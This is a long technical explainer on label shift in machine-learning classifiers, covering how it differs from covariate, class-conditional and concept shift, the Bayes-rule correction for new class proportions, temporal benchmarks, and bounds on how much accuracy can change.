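# Label shift and why tests of robustness over time often leave it unmeasured

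## Background: classifiers, data distributions and tests over time

Label shift happens when some of the categories that a machine-learning system sorts things into become more common and others rarer between the time the system is built and the time it is used, while the members of each category look the same as before. For instance, a clinic sees more influenza in January than in July, but patients with influenza have much the same symptoms in both months. Data can also change because the members of a category start to look different. To measure how well a system holds up over time, researchers usually train it on older data and test it on newer data, so the resulting score reflects both kinds of change at once.

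### A classifier and its data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, x, and returns a label, y, from a fixed list. In a spam filter, for example, the input is an email and the label is either "spam" or "legitimate". Developers usually build such a filter from emails that people have already labelled. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those labels. Most classifiers first compute a score or a probability for each label ("92% likely to be spam") and then apply a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

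The joint distribution p(x, y) describes the mix of emails that reach a mail server. For every possible pair of an email x and a label y, it gives the probability that the next message is that pair. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's true error under this distribution as the share of examples in the whole population on which prediction and label disagree. Nobody can observe the whole population, so developers estimate the error on a test set, a sample of labelled examples that they kept out of training. With about 10,000 test examples, the estimate is within one percentage point of the true error 95% of the time, but only for the population the test set came from. If next year's email follows a different p(x, y), an estimate from last year's test set can be wrong however large that test set is.

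### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The vertical bar means "given". In words, the four factors are:

- p(y), the class proportions: how common each label is. For a single class, medical writers call this its prevalence.
- p(x|y), the inputs given the label: what spam looks like and, separately, what legitimate mail looks like.
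- p(x), the distribution of inputs: how often each sort of email turns up, whatever its label.
- p(y|x), the posterior: how probable each label is for someone who has seen the input.

Both splits give the same joint probability, as an example with spam shows. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of email traffic worldwide in 2025 was spam, so p(y = spam) for global email is about 0.45. Suppose, with invented figures, that the phrase "verify your account" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 emails, 450 are spam, and 90 of those contain the phrase. The other 550 are legitimate, and 11 of those contain it. The probability that an email is spam and contains the phrase is therefore 0.09. The split that starts from the label calculates this as 0.45 × 0.20. The split that starts from the input uses the 101 emails in 1,000 that contain the phrase, 90 of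 which are spam, and calculates it as 0.101 × 0.891, which is also 0.09.

Both splits are algebraically valid, so a preference for one comes from beliefs about how the data arise. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania use p(y) p(x|y) when the label distribution changes, and connect it with anti-causal learning, in which a model predicts a cause from its effects. Medical diagnosis is an example because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, diseases cause symptoms. It is natural to think of the disease as coming first and then producing the symptoms. Spam fits reasonably well too, because a sender decides to send spam and then writes the message.

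A classifier's own job runs in the opposite direction. It receives an x and has to produce something like p(y|x). Setting the two splits equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

So the quantity that a classifier estimates, p(y|x), depends on the class proportions. A filter trained on a mailbox full of spam learns both what spam looks like and how common it was in that mailbox.

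Class proportions in a dataset may also differ from those in the world, because the people who assemble the dataset often choose them. Zhang and colleagues describe an image classifier whose builders collected 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, then released it into a world where some of those categories are far more common than others, so at least the class proportions changed. They also describe a spam filter that works until spammers write messages unlike any it has processed before, which changes p(x|y) for the spam class.

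### Measuring performance

Every common performance measure for a two-class problem with yes-or-no decisions comes from four counts, which people arrange in a table called a confusion matrix. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through one set of counts in full. Read as the results of a spam filter on 1,000 emails, in a mailbox where only 10% of the messages are spam, they look like this:

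| | Filter marks as spam | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (the positive class) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Legitimate (the negative class) | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |

Six measures follow directly from the counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all emails that the filter labels correctly: (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.890.
- Recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier labels correctly. For spam it is 80 / 100 = 0.800. Medical papers call the recall of the positive class sensitivity.
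- Specificity is the recall of the negative class: 810 / 900 = 0.900.
- Precision is the share of the emails marked as spam that really are spam: 80 / 170 = 0.471.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error: 160 / 270 = 0.593.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls of all the classes: (0.800 + 0.900) / 2 = 0.850.

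The same filter thus scores from 0.47 to 0.90, depending on which measure its developer reports. Accuracy can mislead badly when one class is rare. In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed cases, only 1% of examples are positive. A rule that never predicts the positive class has an accuracy of 0.990, while a useful screening model has 0.949. Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking, with 0.500 for the rule and 0.875 for the model. With more than two classes, accuracy and balanced accuracy keep the same definitions, and researchers usually compute F1 for each class and average the results.

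Two more measures require the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. Lowering a spam filter's threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the share of negatives wrongly marked as positive at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every spam message scores higher than every legitimate one.

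Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated classifier forecasts 0.8, the event should happen close to 80% of the time (Prati and Johari, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026). Researchers check this with a reliability diagram, which groups similar forecasts and plots each group's observed frequency against its predicted probability. A classifier can be well calibrated over a set of examples without being very accurate (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

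Conversely, calibration can worsen while accuracy and AUC stay the same. Baygin and colleagues took one set of 5,000 scores and made two more versions by stretching or squeezing the scale, which made the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. AUC was 0.825 and accuracy was 0.769 in all three versions. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was about 1 percentage point on the original scale, but 9 to 11 points on the other two.

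### Training on the past and testing on the future

In an ordinary test, developers shuffle their data, set a random part aside and train on the rest. Both parts then come from the same period and follow the same p(x, y), apart from sampling noise. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, observe that a model can look strong on such a test even as it fails on future data. A temporal benchmark replaces the random split with a split by date. The procedure that Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used in *Wild-Time*, which later studies have built on, runs as follows:

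1. Collect labelled examples that carry timestamps.
2. Choose a split date. Everything up to that date belongs to the training period, and everything after it to the test period.
3. Set aside part of the training period's data, typically 10%, and train the classifier on the remainder.
4. Score the classifier on the part set aside. This is the in-period score (papers often say "in-distribution").
5. Score the same classifier, without retraining, on each later time slice, such as a year, and average the results. This is the later-period score ("out-of-distribution"). Some studies also report the worst slice.
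6. Subtract the later-period score from the in-period score. The difference is the drop.

A classifier trained on American school portraits from before 1970 to tell male students from female students scored 97.99% on held-out portraits from the same period but 79.50% on later ones.

The average in step 5 weights every time slice equally, so a year with few examples affects the drop as much as a year with many. Scores from years with few examples are also noisier. With 400 examples, the standard error of an accuracy score can reach 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to produce a small dip by chance.

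A single split date also doesn't show how quickly performance decays. Holzinger and Colletti therefore train a series of models, each on all the data up to a different cutoff, and score every model on every period. For periods that a model has trained on, they use the 30% of the data they held out. The scores show how performance changes as the gap between training and testing widens. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar exercise for language models pretrained on text from different years. Models did better on years near their training year than on distant ones, and transfer from past to future, which deployment requires, was worse than transfer from future to past.

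The drop may also arise because the later data are harder, meaning that even a classifier trained on them would make more mistakes. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that people too readily take the gap between the two scores as a failure to adapt, when this extra difficulty may account for part of it. They instead divide the older model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. If the older model gets 72% and the newer one 80%, the older model retains 90% of the achievable accuracy. The study of language models makes a similar comparison by subtraction. It takes a model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on the test year and subtracts the loss of a model trained on that year's text.

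Comparing an older model with one trained on the later period helps show whether the older model does worse because it is out of date or because the later data are harder to classify. The comparison does not identify which part of p(x, y) changed, because the newer model has learned the later period's class proportions and inputs together.

Accuracy alone can hide the difference, as the spam filter from the table shows. Suppose its accuracy falls from 89% to 85% over a year. Spam may have grown from a tenth of the mail to half of it, while spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before. The filter still catches 80% of the spam and passes 90% of the legitimate mail, and because there is now as much of one as the other, its accuracy is the average of those figures, 85%. Alternatively, spam may still be a tenth of the mail and the filter may catch as much of it as before, but legitimate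 senders have started writing promotional emails, so the filter passes only 770 of 900 legitimate messages instead of 810, which also gives an accuracy of 85%.

The two cases need different fixes. In the mailbox with more spam, what the filter learned about each class still holds, and its developer needs to account for the new proportions. In the mailbox with the promotional emails, the developer needs fresh examples of legitimate mail. Holzinger and Colletti note that different kinds of shift usually occur together, so when the score drops, the class proportions may have changed, the inputs within each class may have changed, or both.

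## What label shift is and how it differs from a change in the inputs

Researchers sort changes in data by which factor of the joint distribution moved and which one, if any, stayed where it was.

### Which factor moves

Four terms cover most cases:

- Label shift: the class proportions, p(y), change, and the inputs given the label, p(x|y), stay the same.
- Class-conditional shift: p(x|y) changes for at least one label.
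- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, and the posterior, p(y|x), stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction.

The definitions of label shift and covariate shift specify what changes and what stays the same. The other two definitions specify only what changes, so they overlap with the rest.

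The phrase "a change in the inputs" is ambiguous, because label shift also changes the overall mix of inputs. In the background section's invented example, "verify your account" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. If spam grows from 45% to 60% of a mailbox, the share of emails with that phrase rises from 10.1% to 12.8%, although nobody has changed how they write. Under label shift, p(x) can change by any amount, as long as all of the change comes from the new class proportions.

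Covariate shift can also change the class proportions. Suppose dry fields lose their crop 30% of the time and fields with plenty of rain lose it 5% of the time. If the share of dry fields rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate of crop failure doubles from 10% to 20%. This is covariate shift because the risk for a field with a given amount of rain hasn't changed. It isn't label shift, because the mix of fields among the failures has changed, from 60% dry to 90% dry.

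Holzinger and Colletti would count the crop failures as label shift, because they define it as any change in p(y), with no condition on p(x|y). Zhang and colleagues require p(x|y) to stay fixed, and so do Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. The stricter definition is more useful because the extra condition makes it possible to calculate the new posterior from the old one. The looser definition describes what can simply be called a change in class proportions. A chart of class frequencies by year is enough to establish such a change, but it is no evidence that p(x|y) stayed fixed.

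Researchers studied this problem long before it was called label shift. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, traces the work back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described it as a change in "a priori probabilities", meaning the class proportions. Amos Storkey called it "prior probability shift" in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. His example was a spam filter used on a mailbox with a different proportion of spam from its training data.

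By then the terminology was inconsistent. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found the case where only p(y) changes under names such as "change in class distribution" and "shifting priors". The confusion was worse for "covariate shift", which most authors took to mean that p(y|x) stays fixed but one paper defined as a change in p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and kept Storkey's term for a change in p(y) alone, which is now commonly called "label shift".

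### What label shift does to the posterior

Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people who have a disease and in 10% of people who don't. When 1% of a clinic's patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 10 sick people, 8 of whom have the symptom, and 990 healthy people, 99 of whom have it. A patient with the symptom therefore has the disease with probability 8/107, or about 7%. If the prevalence rises to 10% and the symptom stays as common within each group as before, 80 sick people and 90 healthy people out of 1,000 patients have the symptom, and the probability rises to 80/170, or about 47%.

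The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. Write p for the earlier distribution and q for the later one. Then

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)  and  q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Label shift means that the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior gives

q(y|x) = [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y|x) × [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so in practice nobody has to know it. The standard method, which Saerens and colleagues already called well known, is to multiply each old posterior by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, then divide by the sum of the results. For the patient with the symptom, the ratios are 0.10/0.01 = 10 for disease and 0.90/0.99 = 0.909 for health. The old posteriors of 0.075 and 0.925 become 0.748 and 0.841, and dividing 0.748 by their sum gives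 a new posterior of 0.47 for disease.

With two classes the rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other:

log [q(1|x) / q(0|x)] = log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] + log { [q(1) / q(0)] / [p(1) / p(0)] }

The last term doesn't contain x, so every patient's log-odds move by the same constant. In the clinic, the odds of disease before looking at any symptom rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. The odds rise by that same factor for a patient with the symptom and for one without it. But the probability of disease rises by about 40 percentage points for the patient with the symptom, and only from 0.2% to 2.4% for the patient without it.

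Label shift can also arise without anything changing in the world. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. If 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom, a model trained on such data would put the probability of disease at 89% for anyone with the symptom, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. In a clinic where 1% of patients are sick, the right figure is 7%. Developers create the same mismatch deliberately when they balance a training set by discarding examples of a common class. Storkey's chapter treats this as prior probability shift of a known size. These are among the clearest cases of label shift, because the people who assembled the data know how they did it.

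Even then, p(x|y) stays fixed only if the recruiters select people by label alone. Zhang and colleagues describe a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison group. The students differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else from the healthy patients who would take the test. Zhang and colleagues classify the case as covariate shift, but p(x|y) also changed for the healthy class, so adjusting the class proportions could not have fixed the problem.

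The recipe gives wrong answers when its assumption fails. In the crop example, someone who noticed that failures had doubled and assumed label shift would raise the risk for a dry field from 30% to 49%, even though the true risk is still 30%.

### The overlap with concept shift

The probability of disease given the symptom went from 7% to 47%. That is a change in p(y|x), so it meets the definition of concept shift used by Holzinger and Colletti and by Yang and colleagues. Yet the disease still produces the same symptoms, and doctors still mean the same thing by the diagnosis.

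Two definitions of concept shift keep it separate from label shift. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for changes in what the labels mean, such as new diagnostic criteria for a mental illness, or the different names that Americans in different regions use for soft drinks. For problems in which the label causes the input, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays fixed, which excludes label shift. Without one of these restrictions, a report of "concept shift" may mean only that a class became more common.

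Label shift leaves the posterior unchanged in the exceptional case where each input fully determines its label. If every picture in an archive clearly shows either a cat or a dog, then p(dog|picture) is always 0 or 1, and changing the proportion of dogs does not affect it. An influx of dog pictures is then both label shift and covariate shift. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues often prefer methods that assume label shift, because those methods work with a handful of labels instead of images made of thousands of pixels. However, covariate shift need not be label shift, even when every label is certain. If the archive switches from photographs to cartoons, the right answer for each picture is still certain, but the dogs look different.

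### Whether the label causes the input

The definitions depend on which factor stays fixed. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use the direction of cause and effect to predict which factor that is likely to be. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how common the different causes are, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

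Their example of a label that causes its input is a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, and the movement produces the image. Reading the digit is therefore an anti-causal task, and p(x|y) describes the mechanism by which people write a 7. If the classifier moves to a stack of forms with more 7s, we have no reason to expect the 7s to look different, so label shift is the natural assumption.

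In other tasks the input is the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of using a genomic sequence to predict how a cell will splice genetic material. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be much the same, so p(y|x) is the stable factor and covariate shift is the natural assumption. The crop example works the same way, because rain affects harvests. In a later review, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than effects from causes, which would make label shift the default for much of machine learning.

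Schölkopf and colleagues tested one consequence of the independence assumption. If it holds, extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model that predicts effects from causes, but may help one that predicts causes from effects. They sorted the datasets from an earlier regression study by causal direction and re-analysed its results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets in which the target was a cause of some of the inputs, but brought no statistically significant improvement on nine datasets in which the inputs were the causes. This is encouraging, but the samples are small and the researchers judged the causal directions themselves. The test also concerns what p(x) reveals about p(y|x) within a single dataset, not whether p(x|y) stays the same over the years.

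The assumption also allows both factors to change together, for instance when they share a cause. Cold weather brings more influenza, and it may also make coughs more common among people without it. The class proportions and p(x|y) for the healthy class then change in the same month, even though influenza still causes its symptoms as the theory requires.

People can also disagree about whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in credit card fraud the input causes the label, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could just as well argue that the theft of the card comes first and leads to the odd purchases, which is the reasoning used for spam in the background section. A rise in fraud is covariate shift on the first reading and label shift on the second, and the two readings lead to different predictions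 for the same purchase. Many medical datasets mix both causal directions because they record causes of a disease, such as smoking, alongside effects, such as a cough.

### Cases that strain the definitions

An epidemic might raise the prevalence of a disease from 1% to 10% while a new variant, which produces the symptom in only 50% of the people it infects, replaces the old one. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 sick and 90 healthy people now have the symptom, so the probability of disease given the symptom is 36%. The label-shift recipe gives 47%, because it assumes that the disease still produces the symptom as often as it did before. This is not label shift in the strict sense, although the change in class proportions accounts for a large part of the change in the probability. The size of each cause's effect depends on the order of calculation. If the rise in prevalence comes first, the new variant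 lowers the probability by 11 points, from 47% to 36%. If the variant comes first, it lowers the probability by less than 3 points, from 7.5% to 4.8%. Dividing a change in the posterior between the two causes therefore requires choosing an order or averaging over both.

A growing research field raises a similar problem. Holzinger and Colletti use papers from the preprint server arXiv, where both the mix of subject categories and the terminology change over the years. If machine learning's share of papers grew but the papers stayed the same in kind, that would be label shift. New vocabulary, however, changes p(x|y). Both can change a classifier's best prediction in the same direction. In 2010 an abstract that mentioned a "transformer" was probably about electrical equipment, while today it is more likely to be about neural networks. This is partly because machine-learning researchers adopted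 the word in 2017 for a new network design, and partly because there are now many more machine-learning papers of every kind. Holzinger and Colletti call the change in terminology covariate drift, but p(y|x) clearly changed in this example, so it doesn't fit the strict definition of covariate shift either.

Whether a change counts as label shift can depend on how finely the labels are divided. Suppose a dataset uses the single label "respiratory infection" for both influenza, with fever in 80% of cases, and colds, with fever in 10%. When the two are equally common, 45% of infected patients have a fever. If influenza grows to 80% of infections, 66% do. This is class-conditional shift, because the inputs for the label "respiratory infection" have changed, and it can happen while the total number of infections stays the same. If influenza and colds had separate labels, the same change would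 be pure label shift.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* bases a method on this observation. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes that the data change only because some subclasses become more or less common. Most labels are probably broad, and the groups inside a class may be age groups or nationalities as easily as diseases. Catch-all labels such as "healthy", "legitimate" or "not machine learning" are especially exposed to such changes, because they cover everything the developer wasn't looking for.

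The recipe fails for a label that is missing from the training data. For example, a diagnostic model built from 2018 hospital records has no label for Covid-19. The old class proportion and the old posterior are both zero, so the recipe would require dividing zero by zero. The strict definition doesn't settle whether this is label shift either, since there is no earlier p(x|y) for Covid-19 that could have stayed fixed. The model can't handle the new class until someone collects examples of it. The recipe still works when a label disappears, because that label's ratio and new posterior are both zero and the probability is divided among the remaining labels.

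### When labels and a few features move together

Moreno-Torres and colleagues knew that p(y) and p(x|y) could change at the same time. They thought these combined shifts were rarer than the simpler ones, and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, argue instead that simultaneous changes are common in real data, and that a restricted version of the problem, which they call sparse joint shift, is solvable.

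Their motivating example is a model that predicts churn, meaning which customers will leave a company. Two years after training, churn has risen in some states and fallen in others. To put invented numbers on it, let two states have equally many customers and a churn rate of 10% each, and let the rate go to 20% in one state and 5% in the other. Overall churn rises to 12.5%, and the first state's share of departing customers grows from half to 80%. The state is one of the model's inputs, so p(x|y) has changed and label shift fails for the company as a whole. Within each state, though, the customers who leave have the same other characteristics as before, and so do the customers who stay. Label shift holds state by state:

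q(other features | state, y) = p(other features | state, y)

In general, a change is a sparse joint shift if this equation holds with some small set of features in place of the state. The crop failures also qualify, with rainfall as the feature that changes, provided that the fields' other features relate to rainfall and harvest as they did before. If the set is empty, the equation reduces to the definition of label shift. If the set contains every feature, nothing has to stay fixed and any change qualifies, so the model is informative only when the set is small.

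For a customer from a given state, the correction is the usual one, with that state's churn rates in place of the overall ones. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) derives a conditional correction formula of this kind. The new churn rates are usually unknown, but Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data are enough to determine them if sparse joint shift holds and if the features that did not shift are distributed differently enough under the different labels. The proof does not hold if more than half of the features are allowed to shift.

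On real datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues' method reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. That is a best case, but it suggests that the simpler assumptions fit at least some real changes badly. The method's weak point is the choice of features. In the churn example, a person can guess that the state matters. Tasche considers finding the right features an open problem when theory doesn't supply them, and doubts the two brute-force searches that Chen and colleagues propose.

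### Why unlabelled data cannot prove label shift

Developers often have plenty of recent inputs but no recent labels, because labels cost money or arrive late. The clinic example shows how little they can conclude from inputs alone. When the prevalence was 1%, 107 patients in 1,000 had the symptom. Suppose that a year later 170 in 1,000 have it, and nobody has tested these patients for the disease.

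One explanation is an outbreak, which is a case of label shift. The prevalence has risen to 10%, but the symptom is as common among the sick and among the healthy as before, so 80 of the 170 people with the symptom are sick.

Another explanation is a harmless virus that produces the same symptoms as the disease, at the same rate. The prevalence is still 1%, so 10 patients have the disease and 8 of them have the symptom. The virus has infected 90 of the other 990, and 72 of those have the symptom. The remaining 900 have the symptom at the same 10% rate as before, which adds 90. The total is 8 + 72 + 90 = 170. This is class-conditional shift with no change in the class proportions.

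A patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease in the outbreak and a 5% chance with the look-alike, even though the unlabelled records are the same in both. Recording more symptoms doesn't help, because the 90 people with the harmless virus match the sick in everything the clinic records. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme version, in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" overnight, so every correct answer changes although the pictures stay the same.

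Unlabelled data can, however, disprove label shift. If the symptom still occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, its overall frequency must lie between 10% and 80% at any prevalence. If only 5% of a clinic's patients have the symptom, p(x|y) must have changed. The check is stricter with more inputs, because their whole later distribution must be a mixture of the earlier class distributions. Passing the check shows only that label shift could explain the data, and the look-alike virus could explain them equally well.

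Statistical tests have the same problem. Saerens and colleagues propose one that compares how well the old and the new class proportions account for the later inputs. Its derivation assumes that p(x|y) is fixed, so with enough patients it would indicate a change in prevalence both in the outbreak, correctly, and with the look-alike virus, wrongly. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest ways to work out from inputs alone whether the cause or the mechanism changed, but they present these as rough ideas, and the methods need further assumptions, such as that the effect is a fixed function of the cause plus independent random noise of a particular form.

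A few labels help more than any amount of unlabelled data in telling an outbreak from the look-alike. If the clinic tests 20 of the patients who have the symptom, it should find about nine cases of the disease in an outbreak and about one with the look-alike. Confirming that p(x|y) has stayed fixed takes more labels, because the clinic needs enough examples of every class to compare with the earlier ones. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 patients contains about 10 sick people, which is too few to tell reliably whether the rate of the symptom among the sick is still 80% or has fallen to 60%.

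## The argument that label shift matters less for predictive performance

One view is that label shift harms a classifier's predictions less than a change in what the classes look like. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from an experiment that a change in p(x|y) is "far more damaging" than a change in p(y).

They built one image generator for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals) and kept the generators fixed, so they could change the class proportions without changing p(x|y). They then trained classifiers on 5,000 generated images and tested them all on the same 2,000 images, with the three classes equally common. Classifiers trained on equal proportions got 97.7% right, and those trained on a 70/20/10 mix got 97.4%. When the training images had equal proportions but heavy random noise, accuracy fell to 76.9% on average, although it varied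 widely across the three training runs.

The result has weaknesses. Khorasani and colleagues describe the noise and the imbalance as similar in size, but the values in their appendix measure only the class proportions, which noise doesn't change. So the experiment doesn't show that equally large changes had such different effects. The comparison with balanced training also understates the drop. On held-out images from its own 70/20/10 mix, the classifier scored 98.8%, so it lost 1.4 points on the balanced test, against 0.5 for the classifier trained on equal proportions. That is still far less than the 21 points lost with heavy noise. Most importantly, the three classes are so easy to tell apart that the best possible classifier would mislabel only 0.23% of the images.

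An experiment on such easy classes can't show that label shift is mild in general. That would take a general argument, and no single paper appears to give one in full. The version below is a reconstruction from results in several papers. It has four premises:

1. Under label shift, a fixed classifier keeps its recall in every class.
2. Its accuracy can therefore change by no more than the distance between the old and new class proportions, multiplied by the gap between its highest and lowest recall.
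3. Where the classes barely overlap, even the ideal response to the new proportions gains little.
4. That response requires only the new proportions, and no new knowledge of what each class looks like.

### Whether recall stays fixed

A fixed classifier always gives the same input the same label, so its recall for a class depends only on p(x|y). Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so recall can't change, apart from sampling noise.

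The argument is valid, but real changes may not meet its condition. Researchers debated this in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2005, when many used ROC curves to predict how a classifier would perform under new class proportions. Webb and Ting (2005) warned in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* that such predictions fail when a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates, or when the inputs cause the class.

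In their example of inputs that cause the class, a golfer plays only on days when the weather is pleasant and he is free. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all days are pleasant and that he is free on half of all days, regardless of the weather. Out of 100 days, he plays on 25 and doesn't play on 75. A classifier that looks only at the weather and predicts "no golf" on unpleasant days recognises 50 of those 75 days, a recall of 67%. In a worse season, only 20 days in 100 are pleasant, so he doesn't play on 90 days, and the classifier recognises 80 of them, a recall of 89%. Recall rises without any change to the classifier because bad weather now accounts for a larger share of the days without golf.

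Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many other tasks the class causes the inputs. For example, as a heating element on a fluorescent tube production line ages, it fails more often and leaves more tubes with an uneven coating. Each faulty tube still looks like earlier faulty tubes, so recall should stay fixed. But they conceded that recall may change if the mix of subclasses within a class changes. In mobile phone fraud, recall for legitimate accounts may change if teenagers become a larger share of the legitimate customers.

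Studies of medical tests give some idea of how much recall changes in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity, which is recall on the negative class, fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for every percentage point rise in prevalence. At that rate, a 20-point rise in prevalence would lower specificity by between 2 and 10 points. These figures come from comparing different studies, which probably recruited different kinds of patients, so they don't show what would happen in one clinic as prevalence rose. But they suggest that developers shouldn't assume that recall stays fixed.

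Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, go further, writing that strict label shift "clearly fails in most practical applications". Their example is a model that learns from computer-generated images and then has to classify photographs. They also propose a weaker condition, generalized label shift, which is enough to keep recall fixed. It requires only that some representation of the input, meaning a summary the classifier computes and bases its decision on, keeps the same distribution within each class. For instance, two collections of handwritten digits may differ pixel by pixel while the outlines of the digits look much the same. A classifier that uses only the outlines would keep its recall even though p(x|y) has changed. The premise that recall stays fixed can therefore hold under some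 departures from strict label shift, although a developer needs labelled examples from the later period to confirm that it does.

### How far accuracy can move

Write R(y) for the recall of class y. Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by the class proportions. If the recalls stay fixed while the proportions go from p to q, accuracy changes by

A(q) − A(p) = Σ [q(y) − p(y)] R(y)

where the sum runs over all classes. The standard way to measure how far the proportions have moved is the total variation distance, TV. It is half the sum of |q(y) − p(y)| over the classes, which equals the total share that the growing classes gain and the total share that the shrinking classes lose. The bound is

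|A(q) − A(p)| ≤ TV × (highest recall − lowest recall)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The growing classes gain a share of TV between them. None has a recall above the highest, so together they add at most TV × highest recall to accuracy.
2. The shrinking classes lose a share of TV between them. None has a recall below the lowest, so together they take away at least TV × lowest recall.
3. Accuracy therefore rises by at most TV × (highest recall − lowest recall). Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a fall.

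Suppose a classifier has recalls of 0.95 and 0.85 on two equally common classes, so its accuracy is 0.90. If the class proportions change by a large amount, with the first class growing from 50% to 80% of the data, the total variation distance is 0.30. The recalls differ by 0.10, so accuracy can change by at most 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. In this case it rises by the full three points, to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93.

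With two classes the bound always gives the exact size of the change. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, show why by plotting a classifier's error rate against the share of positive examples:

error rate = (FN − FP) × p(positive) + FP

Here FN is the share of positives that the classifier misses and FP is the share of negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. The plot is a straight line, and it is flat when FN equals FP. With more than two classes, changes can partly cancel out, so the bound may be well above the actual change.

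Because accuracy is a weighted average of the per-class recalls, label shift can never push it below the lowest of them. A change in p(x|y) has no such floor, because the recalls themselves can fall. If all cats became "dogs" overnight and all dogs became "cats", a perfect classifier's accuracy would drop to zero, even if the class proportions stayed the same. This is the best reason to think label shift is the lesser danger. One test on social media posts is at least consistent with this view. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), balancing the label proportions shrank the temporal gap in hate speech detection but did not remove it.

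Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a related bound. When recall stays fixed, accuracy can change by at most twice the total variation distance times the error rate of the worst class. For the classifier with recalls of 0.95 and 0.85, that is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, three times the actual change. The bound is looser because it uses the worst class's error rate instead of the gap between classes. But it applies more widely because it includes a term, zero under strict label shift, for changes in how often the classifier mistakes one class for another.

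*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) points out that this theorem assumes both periods have the same classes. A class missing from the training data has a recall of zero, because the classifier never outputs its label. If such a class makes up 10% of the later data and the others keep their relative proportions, accuracy falls by a tenth, for example from 90% to 81%.

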